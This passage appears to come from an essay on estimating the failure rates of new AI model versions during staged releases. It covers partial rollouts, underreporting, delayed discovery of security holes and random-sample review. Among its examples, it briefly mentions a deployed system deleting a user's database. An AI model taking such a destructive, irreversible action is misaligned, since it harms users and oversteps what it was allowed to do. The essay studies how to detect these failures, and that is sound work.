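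Real users supply many tasks that no evaluator thought of. If a company handles 100,000 runs a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, it collects 3,000 runs in three days. But the first users may not be typical. Trusted partners probably make fewer beginner's mistakes than the public and are less likely to attack the system, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence about how the new version handles either. Failures also harm the people using it, which makes a staged release a poor way to look for permanent damage.

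The company has to hear about failures, too. If it learns of a share d of them, n runs without a report give a 95% upper bound of about

3 / (n × d)

If d = 1, three days without a report imply that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Luu's estimate of about 200 affected users per support ticket suggests that d could be as low as 0.005, in which case the same three days imply only that the rate is below 20%. Users will report a deleted database far more readily than a slightly wrong total, so d depends on the kind of failure, and the company rarely knows its value.

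Some failures also take longer to appear than the stage lasts. If security holes take 90 days on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery each day, a two-week stage reveals about 14% of those created on its first day. Gorinova and colleagues describe incident reports, reversed changes and customer feedback as the signals closest to the truth, but say they arrive late and are hard to trace to one prompt or change.

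Public incident records also seldom include the number of successful runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The company involved often decides what to publish, and outside evaluators may not be fully independent of it. For example, METR states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company can estimate the rate of some silent failures by fully reviewing a random sample of runs, whether or not users complained about them. If 300 such runs contain no failure, the rate is below about 1%. This works for failures that are fairly common, but for one that happens once in 10,000 runs, the company would have to review about 30,000 runs before the next update.
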